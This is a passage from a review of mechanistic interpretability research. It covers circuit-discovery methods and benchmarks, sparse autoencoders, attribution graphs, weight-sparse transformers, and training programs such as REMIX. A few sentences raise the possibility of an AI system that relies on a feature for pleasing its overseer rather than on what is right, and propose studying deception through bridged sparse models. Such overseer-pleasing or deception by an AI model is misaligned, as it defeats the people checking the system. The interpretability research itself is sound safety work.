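Syed and colleagues compared both methods with circuits that people had found by hand, and EAP did better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This surprised them, because EAP's estimates were not very accurate. In the docstring model, the estimates had an $R^2$ of only 0.27 with the true effects of patching and tended to be about twice as large. But a search for circuits can still work despite such errors if the most important connections rank near the top.

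The gradient can also miss an important connection. For example, the score might rise by 1 for each unit of activation up to 3 and then stay flat. If the activation is 4 on the clean prompt and 1 on the corrupted one, patching would lower the score by 2, but the gradient at 4 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this problem by adding integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean values. They used five points, which in the imaginary case are 1.6, 2.2, 2.8, 3.4 and 4. The gradient is 1 at three of them and 0 at the other two, so the average is 0.6 and the estimate is −3 × 0.6 = −1.8, close to the true −2. The real method, EAP-IG, blends the token vectors of the two prompts and runs the model on each blend. It is about five times slower than EAP, but its running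 time still doesn't depend on the number of connections.

The change made a large difference on subject–verb agreement, where GPT-2 small should follow "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections, partly because EAP scored the connection between the input and the first MLP too low, a mistake EAP-IG avoided. But on IOI, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6 when they used the logit difference, while circuits based on real patching quickly passed 0.8.

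### How the methods rank

Mueller and colleagues built MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, partly to compare such methods on the same models and tasks. A method can look good or bad depending on how large a circuit it may keep, so they measured faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. They then computed the area between the resulting curve and perfect faithfulness:

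$$\text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $f(C_k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share $k$ of the model's connections. The best possible score is 0. The table gives results for IOI, results for difficult school science questions, and an average over all 11 combinations of model and task.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | IOI, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science, Llama 3.1 8B | Average |
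|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients on whole components | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.61 |
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
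| Patching each connection | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | not run | – |

Patching each connection was too slow for the larger models. It was the best method for IOI on GPT-2 small, but much worse than its approximations on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they had to run it on fewer examples. Like EAP, it also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many at once.

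Task difficulty seems to matter more than model size. EAP's score for IOI is slightly better on Llama than on GPT-2 small, though Llama has about 60 times as many parameters. But within Llama, EAP's score worsens from 0.01 on IOI and arithmetic to 0.09 on the colour questions, 0.11 on easy science questions and 0.18 on hard ones. Llama's accuracy doesn't explain this, since the model gets 79% of the hard science questions right and 71% of the IOI sentences. Researchers' choice of clean tasks apparently makes both the automatic searches and the explanations look better than they are.

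Researchers have continued to improve the searches. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition built on MIB, reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects were particularly effective. Ordinary searches now take minutes. *CircuitKIT* (2026) describes software that ran a version of EAP-IG for whole components on models from six families, in 86 to 366 seconds per run. The largest model had 2.8 billion parameters.

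*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports a circuit for modular arithmetic in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that preserves 82% of the behaviour and took about eight hours to find. This result needs independent confirmation. The paper also reports 97% for GPT-2 small, which got none of the two-digit additions in MIB right.

### Whether bigger models use the same circuits

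If larger models reuse the circuits of small ones, researchers can do most of their work on small models, where experiments take less compute. The best evidence that they do comes from Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They studied Pythia, a family of open models with public copies saved at 154 points during training. They used EAP-IG to find circuits for IOI, greater-than and two other simple tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

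Models of different sizes learned each task after training on similar amounts of text. For IOI, name mover heads appeared after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the models learned to pick the right name. Later in training, heads sometimes lost their roles and others took over, but the overall procedure stayed much the same. It was also similar across model sizes, though larger models used more components.

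In GPT-2 small, copy suppression heads lower the correct name's score, but in Pythia they mostly lower the wrong name's score and so help with the task. A researcher who assumed that these heads work the same way in both models would get the sign of their effect wrong.

Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models could learn, and larger models performed little better on them. They also knew from earlier studies which kinds of attention heads to look for. The result is therefore encouraging for simple behaviours that models of all sizes share, but it doesn't rule out something new in large models. To save computation, the team did not search for circuits in the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models.

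All the Pythia models also share the same basic design and training text. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models of about a billion parameters with different architectures and finds that their circuits differ. The paper suggests that if this persists in the largest models, a circuit found in Llama 3 70B would not transfer to Claude or GPT-4, and researchers would have to search each model afresh. It also raises the possibility that models with the same type of architecture share broader regularities. Extending the result to models of that size is conjecture, but the comparison is a good reason not to generalise from one family.

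Small models remain common in this research. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, uses five Pythia models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters.

### A skill that GPT-2 small lacks

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, give one of the better explanations of an ability that the original small models lacked. They showed language models a few sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and asked for 3+3. A model that picks up the pattern should answer 7. All six models they tested, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, could do this to some extent and improved with more examples.

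The team studied the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with path patching, the technique from the IOI study. While the model worked on the off-by-one sums, they replaced parts of its activity with values from correct sums. If this changed the answer from 7 back to 6, those parts had helped add the extra 1.

Ye and colleagues found three groups of heads. In the examples, previous token heads attend from each wrong answer to the equals sign just before it, where the model has presumably already computed the ordinary sum. The researchers think these heads record the difference between that sum and the answer given. At the final equals sign, "function induction" heads attend to the earlier answers and pass on the add-1 function. Heads in the last two layers then seem to combine this with other information.

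With 16 examples in the prompt, the model got 86% of the off-by-one sums right. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with their outputs on ordinary sums, accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

The researchers also added the heads' outputs to prompts that contained no addition, such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. One head raised the score of the input plus one, another lowered the score of the input minus one, and a third favoured all the larger digits. Together, the outputs of nine heads (the original six and three weaker ones) shifted the model's preference up by one. This is stronger evidence than an ablation, because the heads produced the predicted effect on a different kind of prompt.

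The same three groups appeared in three other models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, though less clearly in one. The mechanism also seems to contribute to other tasks, including base-8 addition and multiple-choice questions whose answers are shifted by one letter.

Earlier work on small models gave researchers a pattern to look for, even though those models couldn't do the task themselves. The function induction heads resemble the ordinary induction heads already studied in two-layer models, except that they carry over an operation instead of a token.

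The explanation still covers only part of the computation. Ye and colleagues traced how the extra 1 gets into the answer, but not how Gemma adds 3 and 3 in the first place. They made most of their measurements on numbers from 0 to 9, and they searched for the circuit using prompts with four examples, on which the model was right only 33% of the time. The task is also as clearly defined and artificial as IOI, so the result doesn't show whether the approach would work on a large model's less clearly defined abilities.

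### Handing the explanation to AI agents

Conmy and colleagues automated the search for connections but left people to explain them. Lieberum and colleagues similarly wrote that the field had made significant progress in tracing where information flows, but comparatively little in understanding what the information is. Locating circuits has since become far more efficient, but in a large model it can leave a person with an enormous amount to explain. In a test on GPT-2 XL, the circuits in *IBCircuit* had between 30,000 and 70,000 connections. That is only 1% to 3% of the total, but the upper figure is twice the number of connections in all of GPT-2 small.

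Several groups are now trying to automate parts of circuit analysis with language models. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a system that receives 20 prompts and a list of the components in a circuit. An AI agent proposes hypotheses about each component separately and designs experiments to test them. A language model then groups components that seem to do the same job. *ADAG* (2026) does something similar for attribution graphs, which show how learned features contribute to one output. One language model proposes a description for each group of features, and another scores it.

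It is difficult to tell whether an agent's explanation of a circuit is right. Published human explanations are the obvious standard, but the one for indirect object identification (IOI) is incomplete, and the agent's underlying model may have been trained on text about it. An agent could therefore score lower for finding something people had missed, or higher for repeating the literature.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 84 circuits that researchers have already located. The agent has to assign each component one of a few general roles, describe what the component does, and work out the circuit's overall task. But the circuits average only 1.94 components and have at most 10, compared with 26 heads in the IOI circuit. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that agents can explain a circuit with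 thousands of connections.

*Slaying the Hydra* (October 2026), a paper on finding circuits whose components interact, reports that its researchers used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra to debug code and run experiments but interpreted the results themselves. One team's choice doesn't show that the models would have failed at interpretation, but nobody has yet shown that an agent can explain a large circuit well enough for an auditor to rely on it.

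## Did sparse dictionary methods replace small-circuit work?

Automating the explanation of components doesn't help much if a component has several unrelated roles, as most attention heads in GPT-2 small apparently do. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) examined all 144 heads and found only 14 that seemed to do one kind of thing. They estimate that about 90% have at least two unrelated roles.

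One of these is head 10.2, which the IOI study lists as a backup name mover. It also copies digits from earlier in the text, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and helps to complete web addresses. When Kissane and colleagues removed each head in layer 10 in turn, removing 10.2 did the most damage on both tasks. "Backup name mover" clearly describes only a small part of what 10.2 does. The 90% is a rough figure, though, because they judged every head by hand from ten examples of what it writes.

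In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue that circuits made of heads and neurons are hard to interpret and unsuitable for many practical uses, because these components often do several jobs. They propose building circuits from features that a second network learns from the model's activations. If they are right, the small-circuit program described networks in the wrong units, and its explanations can be interpreted only on a narrow range of inputs where the components' other jobs don't show. Researchers would then do better to start again with learned features. That argument depends on whether the learned features are better units.

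### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. On this account, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but this does little harm if only a few concepts are active at once.

Suppose a network with two neurons represents three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first neuron is active for both the first and third concepts, so it is hard to interpret alone, even though each concept has a separate direction.

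A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover such directions from the activations alone. For each activation vector $x$ it computes a long list of feature strengths $f_i$, none of them negative, and uses them to rebuild the vector:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $b$ is a constant vector. Training adjusts the directions and the way the SAE computes the strengths so as to minimise

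$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

on average over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the features, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

In the two-neuron example, the SAE could rebuild the activation (3, 4) from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, for a penalty of $7\lambda$, or from 5 units of the third direction, for a penalty of $5\lambda$. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the single feature. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best strength for that feature is 4.95 rather than 5, because the slight decrease reduces the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. So an SAE that has found the right direction will still tend to underestimate how strongly the feature is present.

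This formula has no term for whether people can understand the features. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) point out that the formula is only a substitute for the goal of finding meaningful features. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers can't directly check the features an SAE finds against them.

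### Circuits made of features

Marks and colleagues worked with Pythia-70M and with Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. In Pythia, each SAE has 32,768 features for activation vectors of 512 numbers. Their method has three steps:

1. Write each activation as the sum of its SAE features and an error term, which holds whatever the SAE failed to rebuild. The sum is exact, so the model's output stays the same.
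2. Run the model on pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Use gradients to estimate how much patching each feature or error term would change the model's preference between "is" and "are".
3. Keep the features and error terms whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, then select the connections between them in the same way.

Marks and colleagues changed the units of analysis but kept most of the procedure from small-circuit work. The IOI team would have been familiar with the matched prompts, the patching, the difference between two answers as a measure, and the use of mean ablation to test faithfulness.

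The new circuits were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. On subject–verb agreement, about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance, while around 1,500 neurons explained only half. In Gemma the numbers were about 500 and 50,000. The comparison favors the features, though, because a single error term contains everything the SAE missed at that point in the model. Removing the error terms for the residual stream severely reduced performance.

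Even these circuits were too large to read comfortably. To get circuits small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Each of these smaller circuits had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning that it accounted for only about a fifth of the model's performance. Their features do suggest a sensible explanation of how the models handle sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees has". Some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural, and others mark where the clause about the teacher begins and ends, so that the model can carry the information about "girl" to the verb.

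Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, had similar trouble when they applied the method to ambiguous sentences. In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill is the thing signed if a comma comes next, but the subject of a new clause if "was" comes next. Their Pythia circuit for such sentences had 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48, meaning its preference between the readings was far stronger than the full model's. For another kind of sentence, a circuit with 155 features scored 0.20. Getting close to 1 would have taken many hundreds of features in Pythia and over 1,000 in Gemma.

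The researchers still learned that the models had features for both readings active at the same time. Many of the important features concerned grammar, but some reflected irrelevant clues. Studies of attention heads had often produced plausible accounts that left much unexplained, and replacing heads with features did not solve that problem.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues' best argument for feature circuits is a practical experiment. They trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The labels therefore could not show whether a classifier had learned to recognise profession or gender.

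They then computed a feature circuit for each classifier and looked at texts that activated each feature. They judged 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit irrelevant to profession. One such feature promoted words associated with women. They set the features they had judged irrelevant to zero and, in another version, also retrained the classifier's final layer on the same biased data.

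The table gives results, as percentages, on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. "Gender" is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which should be 50%. "Worst group" is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
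|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Remove features judged irrelevant | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| Remove them and retrain | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Remove neurons chosen using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
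| Train on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

With retraining, the edited classifiers did about as well as ones trained on balanced labels, even though the researchers edited them without such labels. The researchers also tried the same edit with neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced labels to pick the neurons, the results were much worse.

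Marks and colleagues had a safety problem in mind. If people reward an AI system for answers they approve of, "what people approve of" and "what is right" may fit the training data equally well, just as gender and profession did here. Someone who could see which one the system relied on might be able to remove the wrong one.

No head-based circuit study had produced a result as useful as this. But a feature for pleasing the overseer might not be as easy to recognise from a list of example texts as a feature for gender. Other methods can also solve the problem. The concept bottleneck, which adapts an existing method and classifies texts by how closely they match a list of concepts, beat feature removal on Gemma until the researchers retrained the classifier.

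The same paper also addresses streetlight selection. Marks and colleagues automatically grouped examples from a large body of text and computed circuits for thousands of the groups, so nobody had to pick a convenient task. One group looked like a single skill, continuing a numbered sequence, but its circuit combined a general tendency to count upwards with features that copied patterns from earlier in the text. They say that judging the quality of these groups and circuits is still an open problem.

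### Attribution graphs

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, including Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, extended the approach to one of the company's production models. They used transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to reproduce what an MLP computes instead of rebuilding an activation. In their version, a feature in one layer could also contribute to the MLP outputs of later layers.

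For a given prompt, they replaced the MLPs with these features and held the attention patterns fixed. They could then calculate each feature's effect on another by multiplying and adding, without patching every feature separately. The result is an attribution graph for that prompt.

In their best-known example, the model has to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The model apparently identified Texas as an intermediate step, although it never mentioned the state. An auditor would like to see such unspoken steps in cases that matter more.

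Attribution graphs draw heavily on the earlier circuit studies. Researchers checked the graphs by changing features and observing the output, much as the IOI team had done with attention heads. Each graph covers a single prompt, a narrower scope than the IOI study's 15 templates.

The Anthropic researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues describe two further problems. The graphs don't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do, which the IOI study also left partly open. Connections between features are also noisy when measured across all text, so getting a clean circuit means computing a new graph for every prompt. They add that Kamath and colleagues later made progress on attention but usually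 did not find simple attention circuits.

### Testing dictionaries on a circuit people already knew

IOI was useful for testing the methods that were supposed to replace it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) used it to test whether a small SAE could find the right attention heads. They trained the SAE on head outputs from just ten prompts. Half were normal IOI sentences, and the other half replaced the repeated name with a third name, so they had no right answer.

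For each head and prompt, they recorded only which feature was strongest. If a head's strongest features were 7 and 12 on the normal sentences and 12 and 30 on the altered ones, only feature 7 of the three would be specific to the task, so the head would score 1/3. Heads with high scores went into the circuit.

The method usually took less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small. It matched the published circuits for IOI, greater-than and docstrings better than ACDC and two older methods did, except for the connections in the docstring circuit. It also found IOI's negative name movers, which ACDC tended to miss. But O'Neill and Bui treat the published circuits as ground truth, so a method would score lower for finding a real component that people had overlooked. The output is also still a list of heads, so here the SAE only speeds up the older kind of analysis.

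Kissane and colleagues used SAEs to find out how the model represents the position of the repeated name, which the S-inhibition heads rely on. The IOI study had left open whether the signal was, for example, the name's place in the sentence or the distance between its two mentions.

Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on attention layer outputs and removed the layer 5 features one by one. Three of these features noticeably affected the logit difference. All three responded to repeated names, depending on whether the first mention came before or after the word "and". The researchers therefore guessed that the position signal contained only whether the first mention came before or after "and".

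They tested the guess by patching, without using the SAEs. They replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from sentences that had other names and extra text in two places, but had the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against a baseline of setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%.

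The result also fits the behavior of the induction heads, which attend to the word after the first mention of the repeated name. In "John and Mary went", that word is "and" only if the repeated name is "John". The position signal had seemed general, but it depends heavily on the word "and". The SAE helped identify where to look, but an ordinary patching experiment with carefully written sentences settled the question.

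The features also explained an apparent redundancy between two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, numbered 5.1 and 5.5. Kissane and colleagues found that 5.1 mostly responds when at least two words in a row repeat, while 5.5 also responds when only one does. When they altered real text so that only one word repeated, 5.1's average attention to the word that induction would predict fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5's average was still 0.43. This may be why 5.5 is in the IOI circuit and 5.1 is not, since only a single name repeats in the IOI task.

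### What the dictionaries missed

Makelov and colleagues used IOI for a stricter test. The earlier study had shown which facts about a sentence matter, so they could build a dictionary by hand and compare the SAEs with it. They described each activation $a$ in the circuit as

$$a \approx \bar{a} + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

Here $\bar{a}$ is the average activation. The other vectors stand for the right name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The vector for "Mary" as the right name, for example, is the average activation over all sentences where "Mary" was the right answer, minus $\bar{a}$.

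The researchers subtracted the vector for "Mary" and added the one for "Anna" to make the model treat "Anna" as the right name. In more than 80% of cases, such edits led to the same prediction as inserting activations from a sentence that contained the new name. This is good evidence that the IOI study identified the right information, even if its account of how the heads pass that information around is incomplete.

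The SAEs did less well. SAEs trained only on IOI sentences could be used to change the order of the names and, to a small extent, which name was correct, but this required editing more features. With SAEs trained on ordinary web text, a clear effect often required editing 32 or more features. These SAEs did no better than IOI-trained SAEs whose feature directions were random and fixed. Many of their features looked interpretable and matched the roles Wang and colleagues had given the heads, but they were poor tools for controlling the model.

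The researchers had not tuned their SAEs thoroughly, so better training might improve these results. They also found a problem they call feature occlusion. Name mover head 10.0 uses information about both names, and removing either changes the logit difference by about 0.5. The SAEs reliably learned features for the right names but few for the repeated ones, whose vectors were only slightly shorter. When the researchers weakened the signal for the right names, the SAEs learned more features for the repeated ones.

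This is worrying for anyone who wants to use an SAE to list what a model represents, because the SAE could miss something that affects the model's behavior if a slightly stronger signal is present in the same activations. Makelov and colleagues could notice the gap only because people had already studied this circuit by hand.

### Disappointment with SAEs, and a second look at neurons

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in SAEs, but in March 2025 it published negative results on practical tasks. Its main experiment tested ways to detect harmful requests. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the activations, did better than classifiers that used SAE features, especially on kinds of data that were not in the training set. The team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

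*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2025 studies with similar results as evidence that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries. Probes have the advantage of being trained on labeled examples of what they are meant to detect, so these comparisons don't show that SAEs are useless for finding things nobody expected. But they weaken the argument that researchers should abandon older methods because SAEs would soon give better results.

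They don't make the older explanations any better. If neither attention heads nor SAE features are good units, circuits built from either are inadequate for someone who needs to know everything that might influence a decision.

Arora and colleagues question a different part of the argument, the belief that neurons can't serve as useful units. An MLP computes the activity of its neurons, then mixes them together through a matrix before adding the result to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had generally used the mixed values, which no longer correspond to separate neurons. On subject–verb agreement in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, circuits made from the activity before mixing were about 100 times smaller than those made from the mixed values.

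The researchers then switched to a more accurate way of estimating each neuron's effect, which treats nonlinear steps as fixed multipliers for a given input. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, so the circuits were as sparse as those built from the SAE features of the same MLPs. Neurons also have no error terms, because they are part of the model rather than an approximation of it. The unfavourable comparison in Marks and colleagues' paper is therefore weaker evidence against neurons than it seemed.

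To see whether such circuits were also readable, Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example in Llama. They found 257 important neurons and picked 23 for which a language model had written especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups as Anthropic's features, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. In most of 50 similar questions, changing the strength of a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

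Studying a different model with different units gave much the same picture. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons because they made sense, leaving out the other 234, which risks streetlight selection, or studying only what is easy to interpret. Changing one of the six groups, the one for the general idea of a state, did not alter the model's top answer. In the agreement task, a circuit needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They recommend trying neurons thoroughly before assuming that a learned dictionary is necessary, and say that researchers should have to compare new dictionary methods with neurons.

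### Training networks to have small circuits

All these methods try to interpret a network after ordinary training. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained networks to be easier to understand from the start. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, so that each neuron connected to only a few others. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

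They trained these transformers on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks they had written by hand. In each task, the model chose between two ways to continue some code, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. They used an automatic method to search for the smallest circuit that still performed well on each task. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

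This is recognisably the small-circuit program again, with narrow tasks, small models, ablation and an explanation in words. The test is harder in one respect, because the IOI team replaced removed parts with their averages over very similar sentences, while Gao and colleagues used averages over the whole range of training text, so the removed parts gave a circuit much less help.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the output. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, which limits how many other functions they can have.

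Another circuit closes a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested. It estimates the depth by averaging over the text so far, where an opening bracket raises the average and other tokens lower it. Gao and colleagues realised that long lists should therefore make the network underestimate the depth. If an opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0, two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2. Two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10.

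The network did fail on long nested lists, and also when a code comment before the list contained an extra opening bracket. Ordinary networks of similar ability failed on the long lists too. The IOI team had also used its circuit to predict errors, but here an explanation of one network revealed a weakness in other networks whose workings nobody had analyzed.

Gao and colleagues explained only three of the 20 circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and chose those three because they looked simple. The bracket circuit was less tidy than the string circuit, and the researchers thought it would be hard to trace without examples of the task. Some components also did other things elsewhere in the training text. The researchers say that full confidence in the circuits would require some form of causal scrubbing.

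The biggest obstacle is that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and they don't expect anyone to build or fully explain a leading model this way.

The researchers have instead started to connect sparse models to existing ones by training a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. They suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours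 such as deception, which would bring the small-circuit approach closer to its original purpose.

In July 2026, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* extended this work to single weights. It reported that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse models one at a time. This was not true of the ordinary models in the comparison, including Pythia-70M, and researchers have not yet found a way to rewrite an ordinary model's weights to make them as easy to understand.

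## Tools, training and people

Even if learned features or weight-sparse networks replace the older kind of circuit, people who learned interpretability by studying those circuits keep their skills. Nanda counts field-building among the main benefits of his modular addition work. The argument for this kind of payoff has three steps:

1. Studying a small circuit took little computing power, so newcomers could do original research.
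2. This research trained people and gave the field academic standing.
3. Those people then did valuable safety work that they would not otherwise have done.

There is good evidence for the first two steps. The third is much harder to establish, and the argument fails without it.

### Finding a circuit in a browser

Nanda's software library TransformerLens, first called EasyTransformer, lets users load a language model, save its internal activations and change them while it runs. Its standard example is IOI. The library's *Exploratory Analysis Demo* is a Python notebook that readers can run in a browser through Google Colab, and it loads GPT-2 small with one command. Given a sentence about John and Mary's trip to the store that breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", the model gives "Mary" a probability of 70% and "John" 4.5%.

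Another command runs the model on eight prompts and saves every activation. The average logit difference on these prompts is 3.55, almost exactly what Wang and colleagues measured on 100,000 sentences. The prompts are four sentences in two versions each, so that each name is the right answer once. This pairing is a useful lesson in experimental control. GPT-2 small's final layer normalisation raises the logit for "John" relative to "Mary" by about one whatever the sentence, and averaging over both versions cancels that bias.

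Nanda also encourages readers to guess the mechanism before they test it. For example, the model might collect both names and then use an MLP to delete the repeated one, or it might stop an attention head from attending to the repeated name. Readers can distinguish these guesses by checking whether MLPs or attention heads contribute more to the logit difference.

He designed the library to let researchers see the result of an idea as quickly as possible, so that research would feel like play. He also says the notebook skimps on rigour to find suggestive evidence quickly. That's a reasonable way to teach, but a reader who stops there won't have learned how to test the circuits they find.

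The low cost of small-circuit research let outsiders contribute. Two independent researchers did most of the work on modular addition, while only people with access to DeepMind's models could have studied Chinchilla. When Nanda appeared on AXRP in February 2023, he was working independently and producing learning materials for newcomers.

People could also enter the field easily without studying small circuits. The projects in *results from the interpretability hackathon* include Alex Foote's method for choosing a more varied set of the texts that strongly activate a neuron. This method didn't require a circuit, so small public models and good software were partly responsible for making the field easy to enter.

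### A winter program in Berkeley

Redwood tried to train people on a larger scale with REMIX, the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment, in the winter of 2022 to 2023. It expected to accept 30 to 50 people for at least a month (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022, *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*). Redwood would pay participants for their time and cover their housing and travel. Applicants needed to know Python and linear algebra but didn't need interpretability experience. Those who didn't know how a transformer worked would first build one using preparatory materials.

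In the first week, participants were to reproduce results about induction heads in a small model on Tuesday, test those results with causal scrubbing on Wednesday, and move on to the brackets model on Thursday and IOI on Friday. After that, they would investigate behaviours in small groups. Redwood planned to require causal scrubbing for all serious research that participants submitted for internal review. This was a much higher standard of evidence than the TransformerLens notebook's.

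Redwood Research hoped the program would produce discoveries, but it also wanted to train people, perhaps hire some of them, and practise running a large collaboration in case alignment research ever needed a huge one. Buck Shlegeris thought the expected research results would probably justify the cost by themselves, but he saw strong reasons to doubt this estimate and said the decision to go ahead depended partly on the value of training people and gaining experience. Field-building was therefore part of the plan from the start, not just a justification added after the research disappointed people.

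REMIX produced at least one good paper, the greater-than study, which NeurIPS accepted in 2023. Variengien, who led a team of 10 participants, supervised it. Its first author, Michael Hanna, stayed in the field and helped improve its methods. He co-wrote the paper that introduced EAP-IG and the study of how circuits develop in Pythia models.

Other projects seem to have gone worse. Outside critics who had talked to people familiar with the work reported that many REMIX projects had too little research mentorship and failed in ways that Redwood could have avoided. GPT-2 small takes little compute to run, but newcomers also need time with experienced researchers, and in 2022 few people had ever found a circuit in a language model. The same critics thought the IOI paper was impressive, but no more so than the modular addition paper, which had needed far less than Redwood's budget.

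The organisers were also losing confidence in what they were teaching. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Shlegeris and Greenblatt discuss their growing doubts, and Greenblatt says they were already much more pessimistic before REMIX began. Redwood gave up interpretability research soon afterwards, so anyone who had joined REMIX hoping to continue this work there would have had to look elsewhere.

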